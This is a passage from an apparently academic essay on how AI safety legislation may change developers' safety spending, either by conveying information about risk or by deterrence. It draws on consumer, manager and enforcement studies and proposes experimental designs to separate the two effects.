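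People in this study read advice about their own phones and nothing about official limits, so it isn't a failed replication of the Innsbruck result. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that advice may make people feel more in control, whereas official measures may make them feel dependent on other people's decisions. They did not test this explanation by comparing the two kinds of precaution.

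Their separate question about danger without precautions is also more relevant to safety investment, because the developer's budget in the first section's spending model depends on the risk without any safety work. A developer could conclude from a rule that its models would be more dangerous without safeguards, spend more on safeguards, and feel no more worried overall. A survey that asked its managers only how worried they were would miss this.

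### When a product is illegal

*Consumers Believe Legal Products Are Less Effective Than Illegal Products* (Gershon, Lieberman and Scott, 2025) found a larger effect on perceived safety. In one of its eight experiments, 384 people read about Stava, an invented pain-relief drink made from a Pacific island plant. Some read that it was legal in the United States and others that it was not. On a seven-point scale, safety concerns averaged 3.64 for the legal drink and 4.49 for the illegal one, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation and nearly three times the LED effect.

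Part of the effect may have nothing to do with what lawmakers know. No regulator inspects the sellers of an illegal drink, so a buyer could reasonably worry about its contents even if legislators had banned it for no good reason. The invented drink was also unfamiliar, so people had little besides its legal status to judge it by.

People also expected the illegal drink to be stronger and to relieve pain better. A rule that singles out the most capable AI models might likewise suggest that they are dangerous but also make them look more powerful to customers, which would help sell them.

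Another of the experiments may help explain why the failed LED ban had no effect. About 900 people read about a friend whose body fat had fallen from 26% to 16% on a weight-loss drug. Some were told the drug was legal, some that it was illegal, and some nothing about its legal status. They then picked the photograph that best showed the result. Those who believed the drug was illegal chose a more dramatic change. Those told nothing about its status mostly assumed it was legal, and they chose much the same photographs as those told it was. People expect a product on sale to be legal, so telling them that it is changes little. The participants in the LED experiment may likewise have assumed that nobody would ban light bulbs.

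When Gershon and colleagues told people that the legal and illegal versions of a product were equally strong, legal status no longer affected people's judgements of how well the product worked. People seem to have used legal status to guess a product's strength when they weren't told it.

### From lay people to expert companies

A frontier developer has much more information about its models than these participants had about light bulbs or an invented drink. The more evidence it has, the less a rule should change its estimate. Suppose the original developer's 1% estimate is the average of four equally good studies, and it counts a new rule as a fifth study that found a risk of 3%. Its estimate rises to 1.4%, and its safety spending rises from $9 million to $10.8 million. If it already had 99 such studies, its estimate would rise to only 1.02% and its spending to $9.1 million.

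The experiments fit this pattern loosely. The effect was largest for a drink nobody had heard of, smaller for LED lights and undetectable for speeding. But the questions differed between experiments, and the speeding experiments were very small. Illegality is also a stronger signal of risk than most AI rules would be.

An expert developer may also respond much more strongly than lay people to a rule based on evidence it hasn't seen. The LED participants reacted the same way whether or not the legislators had seen the report, but a developer has lawyers and researchers who can find out what evidence lay behind a rule.

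The people in these experiments mostly judged dangers to themselves or to the public, with no money to lose if the danger turned out to be real. A developer earns revenue from the product that the rule describes as dangerous, so it has a motive to explain the rule away. Experiments on consumers can't show how strong that motive is. These experiments also mostly measured opinions, and Tena-Sánchez notes that people often keep doing things they know are harmful.

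The results apply more directly to a developer's customers, who may know little about AI risk. If a rule alarmed them as the Swiss limits alarmed people in Innsbruck, the developer would lose more business after an accident. If its potential loss rose from $10 billion to $11 billion, it would spend $9.5 million on safety instead of $9 million, even though it still estimated the risk at 1%.

Many people inside a developer aren't experts on every danger either. A sales manager or company director may know as little about biological weapons as the LED participants knew about cataracts. If they have a say in the safety budget, a rule could persuade them to raise it even when the company's researchers learn nothing from the rule.

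## How company decision-makers respond to regulation

The managers who set a company's safety budget consider sales targets and legal costs as well as danger. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, tested how more than a thousand American managers would respond to information about AI regulation. Those who read about regulation rated safety as more important and planned to use less AI than those who didn't.

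The survey ran in August 2019, before the current AI laws, and covered managers in healthcare, transport and retail. Most of their companies adopted AI rather than developing it. The detailed figures below come from an earlier working paper, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* Where it differs from the published article, the article takes precedence.

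### What the managers read

The researchers collected 2,610 responses through an online survey company and kept 1,245. They dropped people who weren't managers, worked for businesses with fewer than 50 employees, said they hadn't paid full attention, or finished implausibly fast. About 30% of the remaining respondents were owners, partners or top executives.

Everyone first read that early adopters of AI were already profiting from it. The control group then read that executives would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of any law. This means that the word "safety" alone can't explain why the other groups gave different answers. Those groups each read one of four texts about regulation:

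- The general text described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies tell a government agency how their AI systems affect safety, fairness and privacy.
- The agency text depended on the industry. Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration planned to approve AI products before they went on sale. Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission would probably make them assess and disclose the effects of their AI systems. Transport managers read that the road safety agency wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles.
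- The existing-law text pointed out that companies could already face liability for negligent use of AI, or for using it to make unlawful hiring decisions.
- The privacy text described the California Consumer Privacy Act, which the state had enacted in 2018 and which would take effect in 2020.

The managers then gave the number of business processes, from zero to ten or more, in which they would adopt AI the following year. They also divided an AI budget among six kinds of spending and rated the importance of five ethical issues on a five-point scale. The table gives each text's effect compared with the control group, with standard errors in brackets.

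| Text | Importance of safety (standard deviations) | Business processes adopting AI | Budget share for AI strategy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | +0.24 (0.09) | −0.55 (0.26) | +3.0 (1.2) |
| Agency | +0.30 (0.10) | −0.39 (0.25) | +2.2 (1.2) |
| Existing law | +0.25 (0.10) | −0.62 (0.25) | +2.7 (1.4) |
| Privacy | +0.19 (0.10) | −0.44 (0.20) | +0.4 (1.2) |

All four texts significantly increased the importance managers gave to safety. The effects were modest, about as large as the effect of the fictional LED ban on perceived risk. The texts had less consistent effects on how much managers cared about privacy, bias and transparency, and none significantly changed how much they cared about job losses.

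Managers planned to use AI in 3.4 business processes on average, and the general text reduced that number by about 16%. The agency text had no significant effect on adoption, and the privacy text's effect was significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the managers and their companies. But the team's own Brookings summary of the published article, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, reports that all four texts reduced planned adoption.

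### Strategy is not safety investment

Managers gave about 15% of their AI budget to strategy on average, and three of the texts raised that share by two to three percentage points. Only the general text's effect is statistically significant. It would have moved about $30,000 of a $1 million AI budget into strategy. The money came mainly from training existing staff and buying software. After the general text, the share for training fell by 2.3 points and the share for software by 1.7, though neither fall is significant on its own.

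The survey defined this category as developing an AI strategy compatible with the company's overall business strategy. That could include a safety review, but also legal advice or a plan to enter a new market. The other categories were research, hiring, training, purchased software, and computing and data, so managers had no way to say that they would spend more on safety. Spending less on training could make a company's use of AI more dangerous.

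The shares also don't measure whether managers would spend more in total. None of the texts significantly changed the size of the AI budget. Among managers who named a budget of at least $10,000, the researchers estimated that the agency text increased the budget by about 38%, but this result was only borderline significant and excludes a third of the sample.

A company that adopts AI can reduce harm by using less of it, much as a developer can by delaying a model. But managers may have planned to use less AI because they expected regulation to make it more expensive, not because they thought it was more dangerous. Brookings also acknowledges that the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour. After reading a paragraph about regulation, a manager can change a hypothetical budget without having to persuade anyone or give anything up.

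### Danger, liability or a reminder

A manager might consider safety more important because an accident seems more likely or because a lawsuit would cost more. Only the first reason, a changed view of the danger, would be an informational effect. The survey can't separate the two because its texts mentioned both legal duties and possible harm.

The best clue comes from the existing-law text, which reported no new decision by lawmakers. It raised the importance managers gave to safety by 0.25, about as much as the general text describing the new bill did (0.24). If managers had treated the bill as evidence that lawmakers had found AI dangerous, the general text should have had the larger effect. The similar results suggest that both texts mainly reminded managers of something they already knew.

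This comparison is imprecise because, with about 250 managers in each group, the true effects could differ by roughly 0.2 in either direction. Some managers may also not have known that existing law applied to AI. Lee and colleagues think the laws were not on managers' minds. If so, even an old law could be news to them.

The general text was also an imperfect test of how people respond to an enacted rule. Managers read that the Algorithmic Accountability Act was expected to take effect in 2020, but Congress hadn't passed it. Only the privacy text described a newly enacted statute, and it had the smallest effect on safety and almost none on strategy. Any effect on safety is surprising, since a law about personal data provides no evidence about accidents. Reading about any regulation may make managers more alert to what could go wrong.

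The transport managers' response is even harder to explain as an inference about risk. They read that their regulator considered its own safety standards an unintended barrier to innovation and preferred voluntary guidance. This text raised the importance they gave safety by 0.57, more than any other text did in any industry, although a manager who took it as evidence about danger should have felt reassured. It mentioned safety standards twice and described companies testing driverless vehicles in cities, which may have made managers think about crashes. The five groups included only about 230 transport managers in total, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

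In retail, the general text reduced managers' concern about privacy by 0.25. Lee and colleagues suggest that they worried less because they expected clearer rules. Regulation may really have reassured them, but this is one of 60 estimates for particular industries and issues, and some of those would be significant by chance.

### Small companies and customers

The texts reduced planned AI adoption most in companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue, which planned to use AI in 16% to 21% fewer processes, depending on the text. In larger companies, the estimated reductions ranged from 2% to 11%, and none was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues think larger companies can absorb the costs of regulation more easily. Frontier developers have far more than $10 million in revenue, so the results for small companies are a poor guide to how frontier developers would behave.

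Company size made less difference to how important managers considered safety. The general text raised the importance they gave it by 0.23 in small companies and 0.26 in larger ones, although neither estimate is statistically significant by itself. Managers at large companies may therefore become just as concerned about safety as those at small ones without changing their companies' plans.

The survey is more directly useful for predicting how a developer's customers would react. When asked who was mainly responsible for ethical problems with AI in their business, 39% of the managers surveyed named managers, 21% named the companies that sold them the AI and 17% named government agencies. Managers who blame the seller may demand a safer product after reading about a new law, which would give the developer a reason to invest in safety.

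But a developer also has less to lose if its customers use less AI. If the original developer's potential loss of $10 billion is all lost business, and a law reduces its customers' use of AI by 16%, the potential loss falls to $8.4 billion and safety spending falls from $9 million to $8.2 million. A law that alarms customers therefore raises safety spending only if their greater willingness to pay for safety or to leave after an accident outweighs the drop in their use of AI.

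### Regulation as an argument for a larger budget

In companies that build AI, safety and ethics staff often compete for money with those who build and sell the products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of safety and ethics work, including work on fairness, transparency and privacy. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff described tight deadlines, small teams and resistance from leaders when their work would cost money or delay a launch.

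Staff told researchers they could win more support for their work by making it easier to do, arguing that it protected the company's reputation and long-term profits, showing that customers wanted it, or citing regulation. When they cited regulation, they presented the work as a condition of doing business in a regulated market, rather than asking colleagues to share their ethical concerns. According to Deng and colleagues, this worked especially well in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments.

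Much of this is deterrence passed on inside the company. A safety team that warns of a fine gives managers a reason to spend more, even if they still estimate the risk at 1%. The team may also exaggerate the penalty. If it convinced the original developer's managers that the expected penalty was $10 billion, they would raise spending as much as if they had doubled their estimate of the risk.

A law can deter companies before it exists. Deng and colleagues found that companies often write internal policies and hire staff because they expect regulation. Suppose the original developer sees a 50% chance that the rule with the $1.5 billion expected penalty will be in force by the time any harm occurs. It should count the penalty as $750 million and raise its spending from $9 million to $9.4 million. Early spending alone therefore doesn't show that managers have learned anything about danger.

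The review calls regulation a "signaling device", mostly in the sense that a law gives people across the company a shared reason to act. Engineers, lawyers and finance staff may disagree about how dangerous a model is and still agree that the company must obey the law. The safety team may then get its budget more easily, even if nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

A rule might also persuade managers that their own safety team was right. Managers may discount the team's warnings because it always wants more money, just as people discount warnings from a regulator that always wants more caution. Suppose the team would call a risk serious 90% of the time if it were serious and 70% of the time if it were minor. Managers who initially see a 20% chance that the risk is serious should raise their estimate to only 24% when they hear the warning, and their spending to $9.5 million. If the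 101 independent legislators from the earlier examples then pass a rule, the estimate should rise to 63% and spending to $13.4 million. Managers would be learning about the risk from the rule, provided the legislators hadn't relied on the same team's evidence.

The studies can't show how often this happens. Most of them used interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. They mainly recorded what engineers, designers and responsible-AI specialists said, and much less often what executives and lawyers said. We therefore know more about the people who use regulation as an argument than about those who decide whether to accept it. An executive who approved a larger budget might have become more worried about the model's risks, or only about being fined.

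Better evidence exists that laws influence which problems staff pay attention to. Four of the studies compared how practitioners prioritized different ethical concerns, and privacy came first in all of them. Deng and colleagues connect this with existing privacy laws. Many staff in Europe said they first learned about responsible AI through the EU's data protection rules. But staff may pay attention to privacy because breaking those rules is expensive, whether or not they think privacy violations have become more likely or more harmful.

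A larger budget doesn't always make AI safer either. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, some companies made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave staff the support or expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues use the term "symbolic compliance" for procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing what a company does. They compare it with the growth of human resources departments after American anti-discrimination laws, when courts treated companies' procedures as evidence of diligence even if little else had changed. A compliance budget would include spending on such procedures even though it isn't safety investment.

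Most of the studies examined older kinds of AI rather than generative models, and the review includes nothing published after August 2025. The review calls for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace of work and the high stakes may lead to different decisions. Safety staff at a frontier developer may have more influence than those at a retailer but also face more pressure to release a model quickly.

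### Penalties in other industries

Companies in older regulated industries have had longer to learn what happens when they break the rules. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) studied whether a penalty for one company frightens others into obeying the law. They chose eight serious penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 businesses in the same industries and states as the penalized companies.

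Only 42% of the decision-makers interviewed recognised a case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. But 89% could identify some penalty against another company, and 63% said their company had taken action after hearing about one. Thornton and colleagues concluded that fear was not the main reason for acting, because most of the companies were already complying. Hearing about a penalty reminded them to check that their procedures still worked. It also reassured them that it wasn't foolish to spend money on obeying the law when competitors might be breaking it.

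Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, similarly thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along with it as long as the 5% were caught. A developer may likewise accept a costly delay if it expects companies that evade the rules to be caught. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to run extra tests, each might delay after a third company was penalized because it would be more confident that the other would delay too, even if neither changed its view of the danger.

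The reminder effect resembles how managers in the AI survey responded to the text about existing law. In both cases, managers paid more attention to a duty they already had. This would matter most at a developer that has promised to test its models but whose product teams sometimes skip the tests under pressure. Its leaders might enforce their own policy after hearing about a penalty at another company, and safety investment would then rise even though nobody had changed their estimate of the risk.

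News of a penalty can also tell managers about a danger. One of the eight cases involved a chemical plant in Kentucky that had fitted iron pipes instead of steel ones to a tank of sulphuric acid. The pipes corroded, about 24,000 gallons of acid solution escaped, and a thousand people had to leave their homes. The company paid an $850,000 penalty and another $650,000 for an emergency notification system. A manager at another plant who heard about this might check the pipes because of the penalty or because of the leak. The 63% who took action may therefore include some who acted because they had learned about a hazard.

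Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers at electroplating and chemical plants about why they protected the environment. They found that particular penalties mattered much less than implicit general deterrence, the cumulative effect of years of inspection and enforcement. A company used to such a system may comply with a new rule without calculating the expected penalty, because it assumes that breaking any rule risks punishment and that it ought to comply. This response combines deterrence with a social norm, and it doesn't require the company to learn anything about the risk that the rule addresses. The effect may be weaker in AI, where developers have had little experience of inspections.

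Gunningham and colleagues also found that small and medium-sized companies worried much more about deterrence than large ones. Most of the chemical companies that cared about their reputation did much more than the law required. A frontier developer is more like those companies than like a small electroplater, so the threat of a fine may explain less of its safety spending than it would in a smaller company. Reputation could explain more, particularly if one accident would make customers and local communities distrust the whole industry.

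Other research gives fines a larger role. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, environmental managers at businesses subject to the US Clean Water Act said how they would respond to hypothetical situations. They were equally sensitive to the size of a fine and to its likelihood, which fits the idea that managers respond to the expected penalty. But their past experience of penalties and their companies' attitudes to the environment also mattered. Managers may calculate much less carefully in their ordinary work than when a researcher gives them the size and probability of a fine.

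Managers' views of regulators and the law can also affect compliance. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* used invented business situations to test whether professionals were influenced by how fair they thought regulators were and by whether they accepted the law's authority. These beliefs mattered only when managers dealt directly with regulators. A frontier developer whose staff regularly discuss test results with officials might therefore respond quite differently from an adopter whose managers only read about a law. Its staff could also ask officials what evidence supported a rule, which the managers in the AI survey had no chance to do.

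## How to separate information from deterrence

When a legislature enacts a safety rule, a developer usually faces a new expected penalty and learns something about how lawmakers see the danger. Its staff and customers may also change what they approve of, and its competitors respond to the same rule. Any of these can change the developer's safety budget within the same few months. To test Dharmapala and McAdams's claim that legislation can change behaviour independently of deterrence, researchers need a case in which beliefs about risk changed and everything else stayed the same. If they can't find one, they have to measure each change separately.

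A developer's safety budget alone can't show whether a rule raised its risk estimate, its expected penalty, or both. In the spending model, doubling the risk estimate has the same effect on spending as adding an expected penalty of $10 billion, and so does a mixture of the two, such as a risk estimate of 1.5% with an expected penalty of $3.3 billion.

### What a rule reveals about the regulator

A developer can learn from a rule how good the regulator is at catching violations. *Audits as Signals* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models an agency that asks companies to report on themselves and then audits some of the reports. The companies don't know whether the agency is strong and discovers every false report it audits, or weak and discovers none.

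In one of the paper's examples, a company with a violation pays 11 if it admits it and 5 if it claims to be clean. Suppose companies know the agency is strong, and it audits half of the clean reports. A company that lies then pays 5 half the time and 11 plus a penalty the other half, so the penalty must be at least 6 to make honesty worthwhile. With a penalty of 6.5, a strong agency has to audit 48% of clean reports to keep companies honest if they are sure it is strong, and 60% if they think there is a 20% chance it is weak.

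A strong agency may therefore spend money to prove its strength, even on audits that find nothing. Suppose an AI regulator hires engineers and starts retesting models whose developers reported no problems. A developer that had put the chance of a $3 billion fine after an accident at 10% might now put it at 50%. If it still puts the risk of harm at 1%, its safety spending rises from $9.1 million to $9.7 million. This increase is deterrence, because the developer has learned only about its expected penalty.

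Researchers can't measure that expected penalty by counting past fines. An agency may impose none because it is strong and every company reports honestly, or because it is weak and can't detect lies. The maximum fine in the statute can also be misleading. In the same example, a cap above 6.5 tempts strong agencies to audit less and collect more in penalties. Weak agencies sometimes copy them, so companies become unsure which kind they face, and some start to lie. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a higher penalty can reduce compliance. Researchers would do better to ask developers what punishment they expect.

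### The same rule, chosen or imposed

An experimenter can hold a penalty fixed and vary what people learn from its introduction. Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2011), in *Sanctions that Signal*, did this with 243 people in Siena. Two players each chose an effort level between 110 and 170 without seeing the other's choice, and each earned the lower of the two efforts minus 0.85 times their own. Raising effort by one unit therefore made sense only if a player thought the partner was at least 85% likely to match it. A third player's earnings rose with the lower of the two efforts.

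Everyone played twice. In some groups, nothing changed in the second round. In others, the experimenters introduced a sanction regardless of what the players had done before. Players lost half a point for each unit their effort fell below 170, which reduced the 85% threshold to 35%. In the remaining 49 groups, the third player saw the first-round efforts and decided whether to pay for the same sanction, and 29 did.

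The sanction increased effort when the experimenters imposed it. When the third player chose it, players who had made little effort responded about as well, but it had no detectable effect on those who had made a high effort. They seem to have inferred that their partner had been making little effort, which made it risky to keep trying hard and discouraged them enough to offset the incentive.

Yet the researchers found no evidence that third players were reacting to low effort (p = 0.63). People apparently drew a conclusion from the choice even though it contained little information. The 2011 paper describes this signal as eliminating the sanction's effect on high-effort players. In *Sanctions that signal* (2013), Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele wrote that it "significantly reduces" the effect. The weaker claim is safer because the comparisons for these players involved about 20 observations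 or fewer on each side.

The players learned about each other rather than about a danger, but developers could make the same inference. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to delay a release, each should delay only if it thinks the other is more than 78% likely to do so. Suppose a new rule convinces a careful developer that its rival has been cutting corners, and it lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival will delay from 80% to 70%. It will stop delaying, even if the rule has also persuaded it that the models are more dangerous. Researchers who looked only at delay would conclude that the developer had learned nothing about risk.

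People may also respond to a chosen rule because they respect how it was made. Tena-Sánchez and León treat this legitimacy as separate from information and deterrence. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, measured something close to it at Brown University. Groups of four played a game in which each person could cooperate with a partner or exploit one who cooperated, then voted on whether to fine exploiters. A computer sometimes ignored the votes and decided at random, and players learned whether the votes or the computer had decided.

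Among players who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated in the next round if their group's vote had imposed it, compared with 58% if the computer had. The researchers compared people who had voted the same way because groups that choose a fine may contain more cooperative people to begin with.

A successful vote also told players that others in their group probably wanted to cooperate. To allow for this, the researchers ran extra sessions in which some players learned that at least two of the four had voted for the fine, although the computer had imposed it. Of the fine's supporters in those groups, 62.5% cooperated. Information about the votes therefore explains only about a fifth of the original gap:

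(62.5 − 57.6) / (81.8 − 57.6) ≈ 20%

Dal Bó and colleagues couldn't rule out that information explains none of the gap in effect between a rule the students chose and the same rule imposed at random. Most of the gap seems to come from the group having decided for itself. Developers don't vote on the laws that bind them, so who chose the rule may matter less to them than it did to the students. But researchers who compared a legislature's rule with a random one could still mistake respect for the legislature for information about risk.

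The motive behind a penalty can also affect how people respond to it. In *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) compared two settings in which the person who might be punished faced identical outcomes, but the punisher could profit in only one. In an AI version, some participants would read that the regulator keeps the fines it collects, and others would read that it doesn't. Because both groups would face the same fines, any difference in safety spending would have to come from what the fine communicated, although it might communicate a norm rather than information about risk.

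### Varying the penalty under one law

A single law may set different fines for different companies, or a legislature may raise the fine later without changing anything else. All the companies have seen the same vote, so researchers can attribute differences in their response to the penalty. Suppose a law raises every developer's risk estimate to 2%. A developer facing an expected penalty of $750 million will spend $13.7 million, and one facing $1.5 billion will spend $14.2 million. A researcher who extends a straight line through those two points to a penalty of zero will predict spending of about $13.2 million. If developers spent $9 million before the law, the penalty can't explain $4.2 million of the increase.

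That remainder would include the effects of disapproval, habit and competitors' reactions as well as information about risk. The method also fails if developers treat the size of the fine as a measure of the danger, since a legislature that triples a fine may have learned of a serious risk. A fine that rises automatically with inflation or a company's revenue avoids this problem because the increase doesn't reflect a new judgement about risk. But companies with more revenue differ in other ways, including how much they would lose in an accident.

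### Asking developers what they believe

Before and after a rule passes, researchers could survey the people who set safety budgets. They would need to ask separately how likely a specified harm is without any safety work, how likely and how large a fine would be, what competitors will do, and what colleagues would think of a company that did less.

Managers may not answer honestly, especially if a court could later use a high risk estimate against the company. Experimenters often deal with careless or insincere answers by paying for accuracy. Galbiati and colleagues asked each player for a range that would contain the partner's effort, paid more for a narrower range, and paid nothing if the true figure fell outside it. Researchers could pay a developer's staff in the same way to predict how many serious failures the next round of tests will find, but not to predict a catastrophe that might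 happen once in decades or never.

Even a genuine change of belief may not change behaviour. In *Shaping societal norms*, Chen and Yeh (2025) had data-entry workers transcribe news reports of either progressive or conservative American court decisions about obscenity. Workers who transcribed the progressive decisions became more liberal in their sexual attitudes and changed their view of what other people accept, but they did not report behaving any differently. A developer's managers might likewise come to see a risk as more serious without changing the safety budget.

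### Duties that apply before fines do

Some laws impose duties months or years before a regulator can fine anyone for breaking them. If developers spend more on safety during that period, they can't be responding to fines already in force, but they may be preparing for later ones. Companies often prepare for a law early, and a safety team hired this year will still be there when the fines begin. Victims may also be able to sue in the meantime, so developers may be responding to the threat of lawsuits.

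Researchers can learn more from the day fines begin. If everyone has known the date since the law passed, developers learn nothing new about the danger that day, so any jump in spending is probably due to deterrence. The lack of a jump doesn't rule out deterrence, because developers may have prepared early. A surprise postponement of the fines would be a better test, provided lawmakers postponed them for administrative reasons and not because they had become less worried about the danger.

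A period without fines may also help developers learn about each other. Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, in *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*, point out that strong enforcement makes it hard to tell whether people cooperate by nature or from fear of a fine. In their experiment, seeing a partner cooperate once without a fine in place, rather than defect, increased a player's later cooperation by 10%. Seeing a partner cooperate under a fine increased it by only 5% over the same baseline. A developer that sees its rivals doing extra tests before anyone can fine them has better evidence that they take the danger seriously. It could respond by spending more on safety itself, and researchers might wrongly attribute that increase to the legislature's judgement.

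### Developers and risks that a law doesn't cover

A developer outside a law's reach faces no penalty under it but can still read about the vote. If it raises its safety spending when the law passes, it may have learned something about risk. But it may also expect its own legislature to copy the law, want to keep customers who now expect the same precautions, or share a supplier with a developer the law covers.

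Developers that a rule doesn't cover can still learn from it, which makes them a poor control group for measuring the informational effect. Suppose a rule doubles the risk estimates of two identical developers but exposes only one of them to the $1.5 billion expected penalty. Safety spending rises from $9 million to $14.2 million at the covered developer and to $13.1 million at the other. Economists often evaluate a law using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places the law doesn't cover from the change in places it does. Here that method would attribute only about $1 million of the increase to the law, leaving out the $4.1 million that each developer added because its risk estimate rose.

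Researchers can make a similar comparison inside one company. If a law about biological weapons convinces a developer's managers that they have underestimated misuse in general, the developer may also do more to prevent cyberattacks, even though the law threatens no fine for neglecting that risk. But the two kinds of work may share staff and tools, so some of the increase could be a by-product of compliance. The comparison can also hide the effect of information. If experienced safety researchers are scarce, the developer may move them from cyberattacks to biology, reducing spending on the uncovered risk even though managers now think both risks are higher.

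Extra work on the risk a rule covers may be better evidence that the developer learned about that risk from the rule. If the law requires one test before release and the developer runs three more, the penalty for missing the required test can't explain the extra tests. Fear of liability or uncertainty about what the regulator will accept could still explain them.

### Narrow votes

Economists often compare bills that barely passed with bills that barely failed, since the two groups of legislatures are likely to be similar in other ways. This is a good way to estimate the effect of a law's penalties. It is less useful for estimating the effect of the information a law conveys, at least if developers pay attention to the margin. With the 101 independent legislators from the earlier examples, a developer's belief that the risk is serious should be 23% after a 51–50 vote for a rule and 17% after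 a 50–51 defeat. With no penalty, the developer would spend $9.4 million on safety after the rule passed and $8.6 million after it failed.

To study the effect of information, researchers should compare narrow victories with wide ones under the same penalty. If the expected penalty is $1.5 billion, the developer should spend $10.2 million after a 51–50 vote and $16.9 million after a 60–41 vote. But a wide margin also makes repeal less likely and may mean stricter enforcement, both of which raise the expected penalty. Party leaders can also produce a wide margin even if no member has examined the evidence. Some developers may ignore the margin and react only to the result, as participants in the LED experiment seem to have ignored how much the legislators knew.

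### Why the date of signature can mislead

A developer learns from a vote only to the extent that the result surprises it. The table shows the case of a developer that faces no penalty and initially believes there is a 20% chance that the risk is serious. The same 101 legislators are considering a rule, and the governor is certain to sign whatever they pass.

| Stage | Chance that the rule will pass | Developer's belief that the risk is serious | Spending ($ million) |
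|---|---|---|---|
| Before legislators state their positions | 29% | 20% | 9.0 |
| After newspapers report a likely majority | 90% | 52% | 12.4 |
| After the vote | 100% | 57% | 12.9 |
| After the governor signs | 100% | 57% | 12.9 |

The developer's spending rises by $3.9 million in all. A study that compared spending just before and just after the vote would find only $0.5 million of that increase, and one that compared spending before and after the signature would find none. Researchers should instead start measuring spending before legislators reveal how they will vote, and track the odds of passage, perhaps through prediction markets or regular surveys of lobbyists. They will learn most from a rule that almost everyone expected to fail.

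Deterrence takes effect at about the same time as information, since a developer should count 90% of a penalty that is 90% likely to become law. Researchers can therefore use surprises to decide when to look for a change in safety spending, but not to identify which effect caused it. To separate the two, they need unexpected news that concerns only one of them. A court might strike down a law's fines on a technicality and leave its duties in place, which would change the expected penalty without providing any evidence about danger. Or a government might publish the secret briefing behind a rule that is already in force. If developers then spent more on safety, the fines couldn't be the reason, because they wouldn't have changed.

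### An experiment with a legislature and a lottery

An experiment could vary the information and the penalty independently. Nobody appears to have run one on AI safety spending, but the studies above suggest how it could work:

1. Participants, ideally people who manage AI projects, each run an invented company that is about to release a model. They read that there is a 20% chance that the risk is serious (a 3% chance of a $10 billion accident). Otherwise it is minor (a 0.5% chance).
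2. Nine other people act as legislators. Each gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time and earns money for voting correctly on a rule that tells companies to take precautions. The rule sets no minimum spending.
3. Half of the participants learn that the legislators passed the rule. The other half learn that a lottery imposed the same rule, and hear nothing about any vote.
4. Half of each group also face a fine if an accident happens, with an expected value of $1.5 billion. The other half face none.
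5. Everyone states the probability of an accident without safety work and the fine they expect, then divides a budget between safety and profit. They keep a small share of the profit in real money and lose it if a simulated accident happens.

Nine legislators who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time. A participant who follows Bayes' rule should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a serious risk from 20% to about 70% when the legislators pass the rule, and keep it at 20% when the lottery imposes it. The table gives the spending the model predicts from these estimates, in millions of dollars.

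| Who imposed the rule | No fine | Expected fine of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Legislature | 14.0 | 15.0 |

The left-hand column shows the effect of information alone. Nobody in it faces a fine, so deterrence can't explain why people spend $5 million more after a vote than after a lottery. In the top row, which measures deterrence alone, the fine adds $0.7 million. After a vote, when people think the risk is higher, the fine adds about $1.1 million.

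Respect for the legislature could still account for part of the $5 million. The researchers should therefore add another group that faces no fine and learns that the legislators voted for the rule but a lottery decided whether to impose it, as in the extra sessions at Brown. The difference between this group and the original lottery group isolates the effect of the information in the vote, because a lottery imposed the rule on both. The researchers should also include votes that fail. After a failed vote, a participant who treats the vote as evidence should lower their estimate of the chance of a serious risk to about 3%, whereas one who reacts only to the existence of a rule might not change it.

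If participants who hear about the vote report a higher risk and also spend more, the belief still may not have caused the spending, because the researchers randomly assigned the vote but not the belief. The vote might have made participants feel obliged to take precautions, and they might then have reported a higher risk to justify the cost. Being asked about accidents a minute before setting the budget could also make people spend more.

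The researchers could better isolate the effect of information by varying how accurate the legislators' clues are. If each clue were right only 55% of the time, the same vote should raise the estimated chance of a serious risk to 29% instead of 70%, and spending to $10.1 million instead of $14 million. The rule and the procedure would be the same, so a sense of obligation should have much the same effect in both cases. If spending rose with the clues' accuracy, the likely cause would be participants' beliefs about the risk. The researchers could also tell some participants the true risk. Any effect the vote still had on their spending must come from something other than information about the risk. The researchers should also leave the risk question out for some participants, to see whether asking it changes the budget.

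The experiment would need about 280 participants in each group to detect an effect as large as the one in the LED study. It would need about 560 in each group to detect that the fine's effect is larger by that amount after a vote. No frontier developer has that many people who set safety budgets, so most participants would have to come from other companies. They would also face an easier decision than a real executive, who may have to tell colleagues and investors that a product will be late.

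### Too few developers

Most of the methods that use real laws need many companies, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose a law happened to cover three of six developers. Even if each of those three increased its safety spending more than any of the other three did, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. With four developers, two of them covered, it would happen one time in six. If a law covers every frontier developer, there are no uncovered ones to compare them with.

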